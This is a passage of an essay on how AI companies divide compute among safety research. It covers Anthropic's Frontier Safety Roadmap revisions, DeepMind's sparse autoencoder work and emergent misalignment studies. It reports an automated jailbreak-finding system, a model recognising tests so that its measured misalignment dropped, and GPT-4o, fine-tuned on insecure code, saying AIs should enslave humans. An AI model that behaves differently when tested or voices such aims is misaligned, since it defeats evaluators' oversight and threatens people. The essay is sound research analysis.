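The incentive to oversell could be especially harmful in safety research. Suppose a researcher's small study finds nothing. With credits, she can say so and try something else. Under central ranking, she may lose her chips if she admits it, so she has a reason to describe a weak effect as promising. A team that has built a safeguard has a similar reason to report that it works, and the company might rely on that report when it releases a model. One partial answer, from Chen's interview, is that a failed bet can still produce a valuable write-up, but this helps only if managers count the write-up in the researcher's favor at the next review.

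### The case for concentrating compute

Some results appear only in large enough experiments, and dividing the chips evenly may mean that no experiment reaches that size. David Luan, one of OpenAI's first 30 or so employees and later a co-lead of Google Brain, thinks this happened at Google. Latent Space asked him why Google couldn't make GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. According to *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Summify's summary of the interview, Luan attributed Google's difficulty in scaling up language models to what he called the "Brain Credit Marketplace".

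Luan's explanation is plausible, given his experience inside both companies and the arithmetic of pooling, but it is one man's account of one failure. Dean gave Patel a different explanation when asked why competitors had better models for a while. He said Google's early chatbots made too many factual errors for a search company and had safety problems, and that Google hadn't quite appreciated how useful they could be for other things. He didn't mention the credits. Both explanations could be true, since Luan was talking about building large models and Dean mostly about releasing them. But if Google underestimated chatbots, it might not have given them much more compute under central ranking either.

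Shazeer gives another reason to concentrate compute. Researchers develop improvements separately and then combine them in one model, but he said that about half the time the improvements don't work well together. Finding this out takes large experiments, which individual researchers have little reason to run. Safety measures may have the same problem. Two training methods that each make a model more honest could interfere with each other, and a company that tested them only separately would not know.

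The argument against duplicating work is weaker in safety research than elsewhere. Five groups that independently check whether a model deceives its users may find different problems, and if they agree, the company has more reason to believe them. If they all built the same tool instead, four groups' work would be wasted.

### The case for spreading it out

The argument for spreading compute is that managers can't foresee which ideas will work. Shazeer joked that when a brilliant researcher is certain an idea will work, it has a 2 per cent chance of working. He suggested trying a hundred ideas, or a thousand, or a million.

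We can use his joke to work out how well managers would have to choose ideas. If each idea has a chance *p* of success and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a company has enough compute for either 100 small projects or 15 large ones. If each project has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 87 per cent with the small projects and 26 per cent with the large ones. To do as well, the large projects would each need a success rate of nearly 13 per cent, so managers would have to choose ideas more than six times as likely to succeed as the average one.

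Extra compute may make up much of that difference, even though it sounds large. An idea that needs 50 chips but gets 20 has zero chance of success rather than 2 per cent, so running a hundred such projects achieves nothing. Whether to concentrate compute on a few projects or spread it across many therefore depends on how large an experiment must be to produce useful results.

Dean suggested testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and scaling up the promising ones. If scale means compute, all those tests together would use as much compute as 100 full-size experiments. Shazeer complained that everyone wants to run experiments at the maximum scale anyway, which he called "a human problem".

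Testing at small scale works only if small models predict how large ones will behave. A small model can probably show whether a new training method wastes less compute, but if it loses track of a task after ten minutes, it can't show how an agent behaves eight hours in. For safety problems that emerge as models become more capable, Dean's method would reject good ideas along with bad ones, so the company needs some way to fund a large experiment without promising small-scale results.

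Accidental discoveries are another reason to disperse compute. Shazeer said that most bugs do nothing and some make the model worse, but occasionally one makes it better. The researchers then learn from a change they had never tried at that scale because they didn't have the budget. No manager could have ranked that experiment, since nobody had thought of it. Following up on such a discovery takes uncommitted compute.

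Chen's flexible pools and Shazeer's planned mixture both leave some compute for exploratory work, but they differ in who controls it. A manager with a pool is less likely to spend it on obviously bad ideas than a researcher with a personal credit, but more likely to divert it to meet deadlines. For the researcher with the AI checkers, the credit is better at first and the manager becomes useful later, so a company might give every safety researcher a small personal allowance and let managers rank only the larger requests.

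### AI agents raise the demand for chips

Agents make it harder to rank projects because they let each researcher propose and run more experiments. In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI says that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began tracking the figure in January 2025, though the text gives no number. OpenAI links the rise to greater use of its coding agents but notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from the agents. They also don't separate safety researchers from other researchers.

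Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than its human staff. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human labour. These figures measure running time, so they don't mean that agents produced three times as much useful research. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene at least once.

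The agents also run on chips. In mid-August, the median researcher's agent use cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. The 20 chips for the hypothetical small study would cost $960 a day. The comparison is rough because the agent figures use customer prices, but it suggests that a heavy user's agents can now use as much compute as a modest experiment.

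The time needed to write code used to limit how many experiments a researcher could run. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as such limits disappear. Agents could build the small study for the researcher in the example much faster, and perhaps get her the evidence she needs under central ranking. But they also speed up everyone else's work, so her project would compete with many more at review.

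Shazeer told Patel that the largest experiments are the one thing automated research doesn't speed up, because a company can run only one at a time and then needs good people to work out together what happened. If agents produce ten times as many promising small results, but the company can still run only the same few large experiments, managers have to reject a much higher proportion of good ideas. For now, agents give managers little help in choosing among them. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote, and the company says that people still set its research priorities.

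## Anthropic's published safety roadmap and how it is revised

Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, decides privately which safety projects get computing power. Since February 2026, it has also published the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, requires it to keep such a list.

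Anthropic added this requirement in version 3.0 of the policy. Under earlier versions, if a model gained certain abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have specific protections in place or pause. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. To compensate, Anthropic promised to be more open about its plans and the risks of its models. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) described the Roadmap's targets as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it would openly grade its progress.

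Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will influence how it divides its resources. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), some safety work is hard to prioritise and resource because it needs several parts of the company to cooperate and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A public goal can put pressure on all those parts of the company at once.

### The goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists its current goals and logs every change. Anthropic archives its old goals in *Previous goals* (2026). Anthropic began with eight goals and added two in October 2026.

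| Goal | Area | Target date | Kind of work | Status after the October revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start "moonshot R&D" projects, then finish their first stage | Security | 1 April 2026, then 30 September 2026 | Open-ended research | Completed |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | Safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Deliverable | Completed |
| Policy proposals for governments | Policy | 1 July 2026 | Deliverable | Completed |
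| Uphold Claude's Constitution | Alignment | 1 October 2026 | Mixed | Retired |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms outside testers | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Mixed | Completed |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Mixed | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | Several | 1 January 2027 | Deliverable | Open |
| A long list of security improvements | Security | 1 July 2027 | Deliverable | Open, with additions |
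| Proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | Policy | 15 December 2026 | Deliverable | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | Policy | 15 January 2027 | Deliverable | Open |

Six of the ten goals are deliverables, meaning Anthropic could describe the finished product in advance. The three mixed goals combine a fixed product with uncertain research. For example, Anthropic knew how good it wanted its red-teaming to be but had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach that level.

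Only the moonshot projects are open-ended. They explore unusual ways of protecting Anthropic's models from the world's best-resourced attackers. The candidates included a very small research environment under extreme security and a programme for vetting staff in high-risk roles. To meet the first deadline, Anthropic only had to choose one to three projects, begin them and set further goals. It expected each project to answer its main open questions within six months. This is a sensible way to set deadlines for exploratory research, because a team can commit to starting work and reporting back without promising particular results.

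All of this exploration concerns security. Alignment research appears only in the goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Alignment is one of the Roadmap's four areas, but it has had no dated goal since Anthropic retired that one in October. The company still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date and to audit its models' alignment systematically. It says it is considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

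### How Anthropic changes a goal

Anthropic does not say who must approve a change to a goal in the Roadmap. For a change to the policy itself, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make a proposal. The board then approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board would therefore have to agree before Anthropic could stop keeping a Roadmap, but Anthropic may be able to postpone a goal without the board's approval.

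The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry out the policy, which makes this officer the obvious person to object if a Roadmap project lost its staff or chips. But Anthropic doesn't define "sufficient", so the officer can't point to a required amount.

Readers can follow changes to Anthropic's roadmap more easily than the decisions behind them. Anthropic's log has 12 entries dated from 2 April to 19 October 2026, five of them from 19 October. The entries range from retiring a goal to correcting a wrong date. Anthropic does not mention the security incidents of July 2026 in the log, although it changed other plans because of them. When Anthropic completes or significantly changes a goal, it archives the old version with the target date, the status and an explanation, so readers can compare the wordings. Three of the seven goals Anthropic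 listed in June remained after the October revision.

Anthropic also has to discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these reports and send them to the board and the trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not how good the results were. The reviewer could presumably confirm that Anthropic keeps a Roadmap and reports on it, but would not judge whether Anthropic met a goal.

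Anthropic publishes a redacted version of the Roadmap and shares the full text with all full-time employees, the board and the trust. Outsiders therefore could not tell if Anthropic weakened a redacted part, though its staff could.

The main restriction on weakening a goal is Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" doing so just because it can't achieve the goal. The company can still lower or delay a goal if it considers other work more important.

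### Internal red-teaming from start to finish

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's models have classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. The company also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways to get past such safeguards.

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants could collectively. It would judge success in a report, based on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'. It had a technical approach in mind but warned that this was a research problem and that progress might be hard to predict.

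Anthropic then built an automated system and compared it with bounties the company had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

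This is a strong result if Anthropic scored the attacks fairly. The 24 pairs aren't independent, because the same eight questions recur and a trick that beats one classifier may well beat the next. But even if only the eight questions are treated as independent, a system that was only as good as the best humans would beat them on all eight about once in 256 tries.

The result may not meet every part of the goal. The goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, but Anthropic reports a comparison only for biological ones. It compared its system with the best single submission for each pair, although a crowd may also be valuable for finding many different jailbreaks. Anthropic has not yet explained how it scored the attacks, but it plans to publish a longer account.

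Anthropic says how long the system ran but not how many chips it used. At $2 per GPU-hour, two days would cost about $10,000 on 100 chips and about $1 million on 10,000 chips. Anthropic could still afford the larger sum, but a safety team would have to compete much harder for that many chips.

### A delayed goal and a retired one

The moonshot goal went less smoothly. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had chosen two projects. One was the small, highly secure research environment, which would show how much such security slows researchers down. The team was to list the components it needed and make a first estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May. The other, due on 30 September, was a prototype for "provable inference", a way of proving which model produced an output, so that an attacker could not secretly replace or alter the model.

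On 5 May, ten days before the first of these deadlines, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. It had decided to "focus the relevant resources" on its long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would bring greater safety benefits. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks, an important part of the secure environment, were feasible within one to two years. Exploratory safety work therefore lost resources to priority safety work, even though both were on the Roadmap. Anthropic did not say whether the resources were people, chips or money.

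In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the secure-environment project. It said it had made the list and built prototype environments, but had not focused on the physical security controls the project was meant to simulate, "in favor of other work". The archive nonetheless marks the moonshot goal as completed on 30 September.

The project still seems to have been worthwhile. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were practical, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The team working on provable inference had also built a prototype that checked outputs from deployed models. If Anthropic had cancelled the secure environment in May, it might not have learned that its doubts were at least partly wrong.

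Red-teaming was easier to grade because Anthropic had chosen the comparison in advance. For the secure environment, it had to decide afterwards which components were substantive. This difficulty is common in exploratory research, where a team may call part of its original plan unimportant because the work showed that it was, or just as easily because it ran out of time.

Anthropic changed its goal on Claude's Constitution twice. It had promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, it "clarified" that the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new text, internally or externally. If it revised the text on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 August, the deadline for publishing would move from 30 May to 30 October. The change makes sense if the public text should describe the models in use, but it can give the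 company much more time.

When it retired the goal in October, Anthropic admitted that it had not tested its arguments about alignment as much as it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later check of another sample found nothing either. Ending such checks can free resources for more useful work, provided the checks would have caught any problem that existed.

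### Results without a budget

Anthropic does not say how much compute, staff or money it will devote to any of its public goals. In its policy, the company says that it will "resource and complete" significant moonshot projects, but again gives no amount. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. They think this would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable.

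An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do during a test. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

Committing to results has some advantages over committing compute. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent could mean several very different amounts, and on most readings it became a smaller share as the company grew. A goal to find better jailbreaks than the bounty participants avoids both problems, and it gives a team no reason to waste chips to meet a quota.

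If Anthropic misses a goal, outsiders can't tell whether the problem was too hard or the team had too few resources. Anthropic also chooses goals it considers achievable, and what is achievable depends on the resources it already plans to give the team. A company that planned to spend very little on safety could set modest goals and meet all of them.

Setting goals without a budget also puts research that isn't on the Roadmap at risk of losing compute. For example, a company's safety teams might have 100 units of compute, with 60 for Roadmap goals and 40 for unlisted exploratory research. If one goal turns out to need 20 more units and managers take them from exploratory research, they halve that research's compute and can still report that they met the goal. A public deadline strengthens a team's request for chips in a review like OpenAI's, so a roadmap can make it harder for an unlisted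 safety project to get them.

No public evidence shows that this has happened at Anthropic. The company has begun to measure the share of compute that goes to safety, but separately from the Roadmap.

### The thinking behind the plans

Anthropic's early planning started from uncertainty about how hard the safety problem would be. Its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing training methods would be largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In intermediate ones, catastrophe was plausible, but a major scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem was essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's task would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world.

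Anthropic didn't know which scenario was true, so it favoured a portfolio of research useful across several of them. The value of research depends on how likely each scenario is and how much the research would change the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and that a research programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe in them by 0.1, 5 and 0.5 percentage points respectively. The scenarios then contribute 0.06, 1.5 and 0.05 points to the programme's expected benefit. A company that planned only for the most likely scenario would miss nearly all of that benefit.

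This argument alone would favour putting everything into the intermediate scenario. The case for a portfolio also depends on the tenth project on the same problem usually adding less than the first, and on the chance that the probabilities are wrong. Both are reasons to keep some exploratory research going even when a company has a favourite plan.

*The Checklist*, a September 2024 personal essay by Sam Bowman, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, lists what the company would have to get right in three successive periods: before AI could do most human research, while AI was taking over much of the safety work, and afterwards. Bowman thought Anthropic's top priority in the first period was perhaps to stay close to the frontier of AI capabilities. If the company fell behind, for example because it couldn't get enough compute, it would lose most of its chance to contribute to safety.

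Bowman treats capability research as a condition for useful safety research, which is a strong reason to give it compute. He has a point, since researchers can't study the dangers of the most capable models without having them. But a company can use the same argument to put capabilities first every quarter, unless it decides how close to the frontier is close enough. Bowman made the priority subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding, such as those in the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the time, the policy still included the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in 2026.

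The Roadmap still reflects some of this thinking. The moonshot projects prepare for attackers that Anthropic may face only in the future, and the planned framework on the pace of AI development could matter most if safety research can't keep up. But most of the goals concern protections Anthropic wants working within about a year. The company may be spreading its alignment research across easy and hard scenarios outside the Roadmap, but nothing in the public goals indicates how.

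### Whether non-binding goals do any good

The main objection to the Roadmap is that Anthropic can change it whenever it likes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In his view, the old safety levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its agreements even if that became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can have aspirational goals alongside firm commitments, but he finds no firm commitments in the new policy, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic.

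Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argues that a public goal can work without being binding, because a company will try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it set for itself. His best example is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the old policy pressed them to. Other staff, many of them busy with other work, then had to build the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth so much effort, but he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something very much like the policy.

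That success came under the old policy, though, when Anthropic gave many people the impression that it would hold back a model it couldn't protect. Staff may have cooperated because they feared a delayed release more than embarrassment. Missing a Roadmap goal doesn't delay a release, so the example only weakly supports the new approach.

Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments is more convincing. He says the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few security measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, which make a model harder to steal. He worries that the company therefore neglected many small, boring improvements. Anthropic later put improvements of this kind on the Roadmap and prioritized them over the moonshots.

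In a similar case, the policy once required Anthropic to test its models comprehensively every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in October 2024 after finding that the shorter deadline forced teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

These examples show that a company needs to be able to change its goals, but not that it should be able to do so without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic could let teams propose any change but require the board to approve a delay or a weaker target. It could also promise a minimum amount of compute to exploratory safety research as a whole and leave the choice of projects open, which would protect the research without committing anyone to an outdated plan.

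In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that the original approach had depended on governments turning such policies into regulation. The commenter thought this had become extremely unlikely, so the new version relies on transparency instead. Another replied that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing, because it could change the commitment at any time. If that is right, the company gave up less in 2026 than its critics think, and its old commitments were weaker than they looked.

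The Roadmap's first eight months give some support to relying on transparency. Without it, outsiders would probably not have learned that Anthropic had postponed part of a moonshot project and tested its alignment arguments less than planned. But Anthropic grades its own work, as Williams and Freund point out, and neither shortfall seems to have had any consequences for the company. Two of its completed goals were a report and a set of policy proposals, which need far less cooperation than the remaining work. Anthropic is due to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and it aims to have made a "strong majority" of its listed security improvements by July. Both goals could slow the teams that build its models, so they will test the Roadmap's influence much better than the goals met so far.

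## Two research lines that changed direction: sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment

Any plan for safety research includes guesses about which methods will work and which problems will matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a promising method, and gave them lower priority in March 2025. A few weeks earlier, researchers at a small non-profit had published work on emergent misalignment, a problem they had found by accident. By the end of 2025, researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all worked on that problem.

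### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers mean, but reading them one at a time doesn't work well because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations and letting the combinations overlap.

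A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate the overlapping concepts. It takes the activations *x* and computes a longer list of numbers *f*(*x*), called latents, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from the latents:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f*(*x*) + *b*₂

The SAE learns the values of *W* and *b* in training, and σ sets small latents to zero. Training minimises

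‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of latents that aren't zero).

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, the second penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. If this works, each latent represents one recognisable thing, such as a question mark or an online scam.

SAEs appeal to safety researchers because they don't require anyone to specify in advance what to look for. An SAE might have a latent for a problem that researchers haven't thought of and so can't collect examples of. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so researchers judged SAEs mostly by how well they rebuilt the activations with few latents, and hoped that a better score meant a more useful tool.

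### What Gemma Scope cost

SAEs were a planned line of research at DeepMind. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released *Gemma Scope*, a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of Google models that anyone can download. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. There were more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

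The team used over 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a fifth is 6 × 10²². At 400 trillion useful operations a second, an H100 would need about 42,000 hours, which would cost a little over $80,000 at $2 an hour. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and storage, and Google mostly used its own older chips rather than H100s. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because storing them for weeks was far cheaper than running the models again for each new SAE.

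Training a single SAE took fairly little compute. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, training one with 131,000 latents on eight billion words or word parts would take about a day on eight chips. The total was large because the team trained SAEs for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Researchers need that coverage to trace a computation through a whole model.

Many university groups did not have enough compute to do this, which is partly why the team released the SAEs. The amount was small for Google, which probably gave up more by having a skilled team spend its time on this instead of other work.

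### The comparison with a simpler method

After Gemma Scope, the team checked whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking the model to help with something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguises the request.

The simpler method was a linear probe. Researchers train it on activations from prompts they have labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns one weight for each activation. It classifies a new prompt by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples, but it takes very little compute.

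The team expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt and the SAE to do better on unfamiliar ones. They thought a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents would be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters, only looked harmful.

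They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training examples, 1.0 on new examples of the same kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

A classifier using one latent could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

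The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored lower than a probe trained on the activations themselves, by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.039 with the ones trained on chat data. On familiar prompts, the drop was around 0.002. The reconstructions had apparently lost information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

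SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. The comparison therefore slightly understates how useful SAEs were, though Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

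Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for making models forget information and for steering their behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared SAEs with probes on many datasets and found that SAEs rarely did better. Two of the DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also co-written that paper, so this evidence is less independent than it looks. Still, the failures covered several quite different tasks. The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and move to other projects, while keeping SAEs as a tool.

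### Less research and more SAEs

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's new approach. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model. It now wanted researchers to try simple methods first and to test their ideas on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that resemble the ones they expect to face later. Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

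The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of its model Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 per cent, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them.

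Yet Google DeepMind released many more SAEs in the same month. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all sizes of the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters. Google DeepMind confirmed in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental research on SAEs still had lower priority, but hoped the tools would be useful to others.

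DeepMind didn't publish how much compute the second release took, but the release's size suggests that the company used more compute on SAEs after the team lowered their priority than before. The decision mainly changed what the researchers worked on. Someone who tracked only compute might have concluded that SAEs had become more important to the company.

Outside DeepMind, the evidence since then has been mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. That is a poor result if SAEs are meant to reveal a model's real concepts, but an SAE that finds a few important things can still be useful. DeepMind credits SAEs and closely related tools with showing that models have internal signs of whether they know facts about a person, and with extracting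 a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

### Was the early work a mistake?

DeepMind thinks it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have learned much faster by using proxy tasks. The compute required supports this view, since the main results on harmful intent came from one layer of one model, and an SAE for one layer takes about a day to train on eight chips. The team could have compared a few SAEs with a linear probe before training hundreds.

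But an early failure would have been less convincing. At the start of 2024, SAEs were new and researchers were still improving the design. If a crude SAE had lost to a probe, supporters could reasonably have replied that a better one would win. By March 2025, the team had tried several kinds of training, and none made SAEs perform as well as probes. Even then, Smith and colleagues wrote that it was extremely hard to tell the method's fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

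Suppose a full research programme takes 50 units and has a 20 per cent chance of success. An early test takes one unit and always rejects a useless method, but it also rejects a good one half the time because early versions are poor. With the test, the method passes 10 per cent of the time, so the company uses 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 units on average and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The test saves an average of 44 units but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. Skipping it is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 440 units, almost nine times what the full programme takes.

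Some researchers hoped SAEs would make models easy to understand. That would have helped nearly every other kind of safety research, so it was reasonable to try them even though they were unlikely to succeed. It's harder to justify waiting so long to compare them with an alternative that needed few resources. With an earlier comparison, the team could still have continued after a bad result, but it would have known how well the next version had to perform.

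The first Gemma Scope was useful whether or not SAEs transform the field. DeepMind says researchers used it to study why models hallucinate, to find secret information a model had learned and to train safer models. Some of the money therefore produced a public tool, regardless of what the team learned from building it.

### An accidental finding about insecure code

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues published the finding in February 2025. Betley works at Truthful AI, a non-profit. Co-author Owain Evans, who leads research there, discussed the work with Filan (2025).

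Before finding emergent misalignment, Betley's team was studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned in training. The researchers trained models to write insecure code and asked them about it, and the models could report that their code was unsafe. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models also gave themselves lower scores than usual. According to Betley, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, the team reasoned that the models had described their code accurately and might be right about their alignment too, so it decided to check. He later told Quanta Magazine that it was "like a totally accidental finding".

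According to Futurism, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, on Python coding tasks with insecure solutions that Claude had generated. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes one exchange in which a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and the model answered that AIs should enslave humans.

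The journal Nature published the work in January 2026. Nature Asia's summary gives these rates for GPT-4o:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code on coding tasks | Rarely | Over 80% |
| Misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions | 0% | About 20% |

The 20 per cent figure comes from questions the researchers chose, so it doesn't mean the model would behave badly in a fifth of ordinary conversations. But the increase from zero is large, and Nature Asia reports that the effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

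Later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. The effect does not come from the training that turns a raw language model into a polite assistant. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that models without this training showed it too, and were even more misaligned when tested in the same way. The fine-tuning also does not simply remove a model's safeguards. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

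Such an experiment takes very little compute. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. If the insecure code came to three million tokens, training a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 24 minutes on one H100. Gemma Scope used roughly 100,000 times as much compute, so even a thousand such runs would use only about 1 per cent of its total.

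### How the companies took it up

AI companies fine-tune their models constantly, so they had reason to worry that a flaw in one small dataset could affect a model's behaviour everywhere. In a later interview with Evans, 80,000 Hours described the broad concern as hard-to-detect misalignment that could arise through normal training.

Two of the DeepMind researchers who had reported on SAEs in March, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, co-wrote a follow-up led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo in June 2025. The team produced emergent misalignment in models from three companies by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. They could even cause it by training only a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest possible additions to a model's weights. This made the problem much easier to study, since other researchers could reproduce it with small changes to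 open models that took little computing power.

OpenAI published its own study the same month, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Miles Wang and colleagues. They used SAEs to compare GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and found latents that corresponded to misaligned personas. Strengthening the most important one made a model behave worse, and weakening it reduced the bad behaviour. OpenAI's success with SAEs is consistent with DeepMind's decision three months earlier to give them lower priority, because DeepMind had said they were promising for investigating mysterious behaviour. OpenAI's researchers didn't know in advance which concept they were looking for, so they couldn't have collected labelled examples for a probe.

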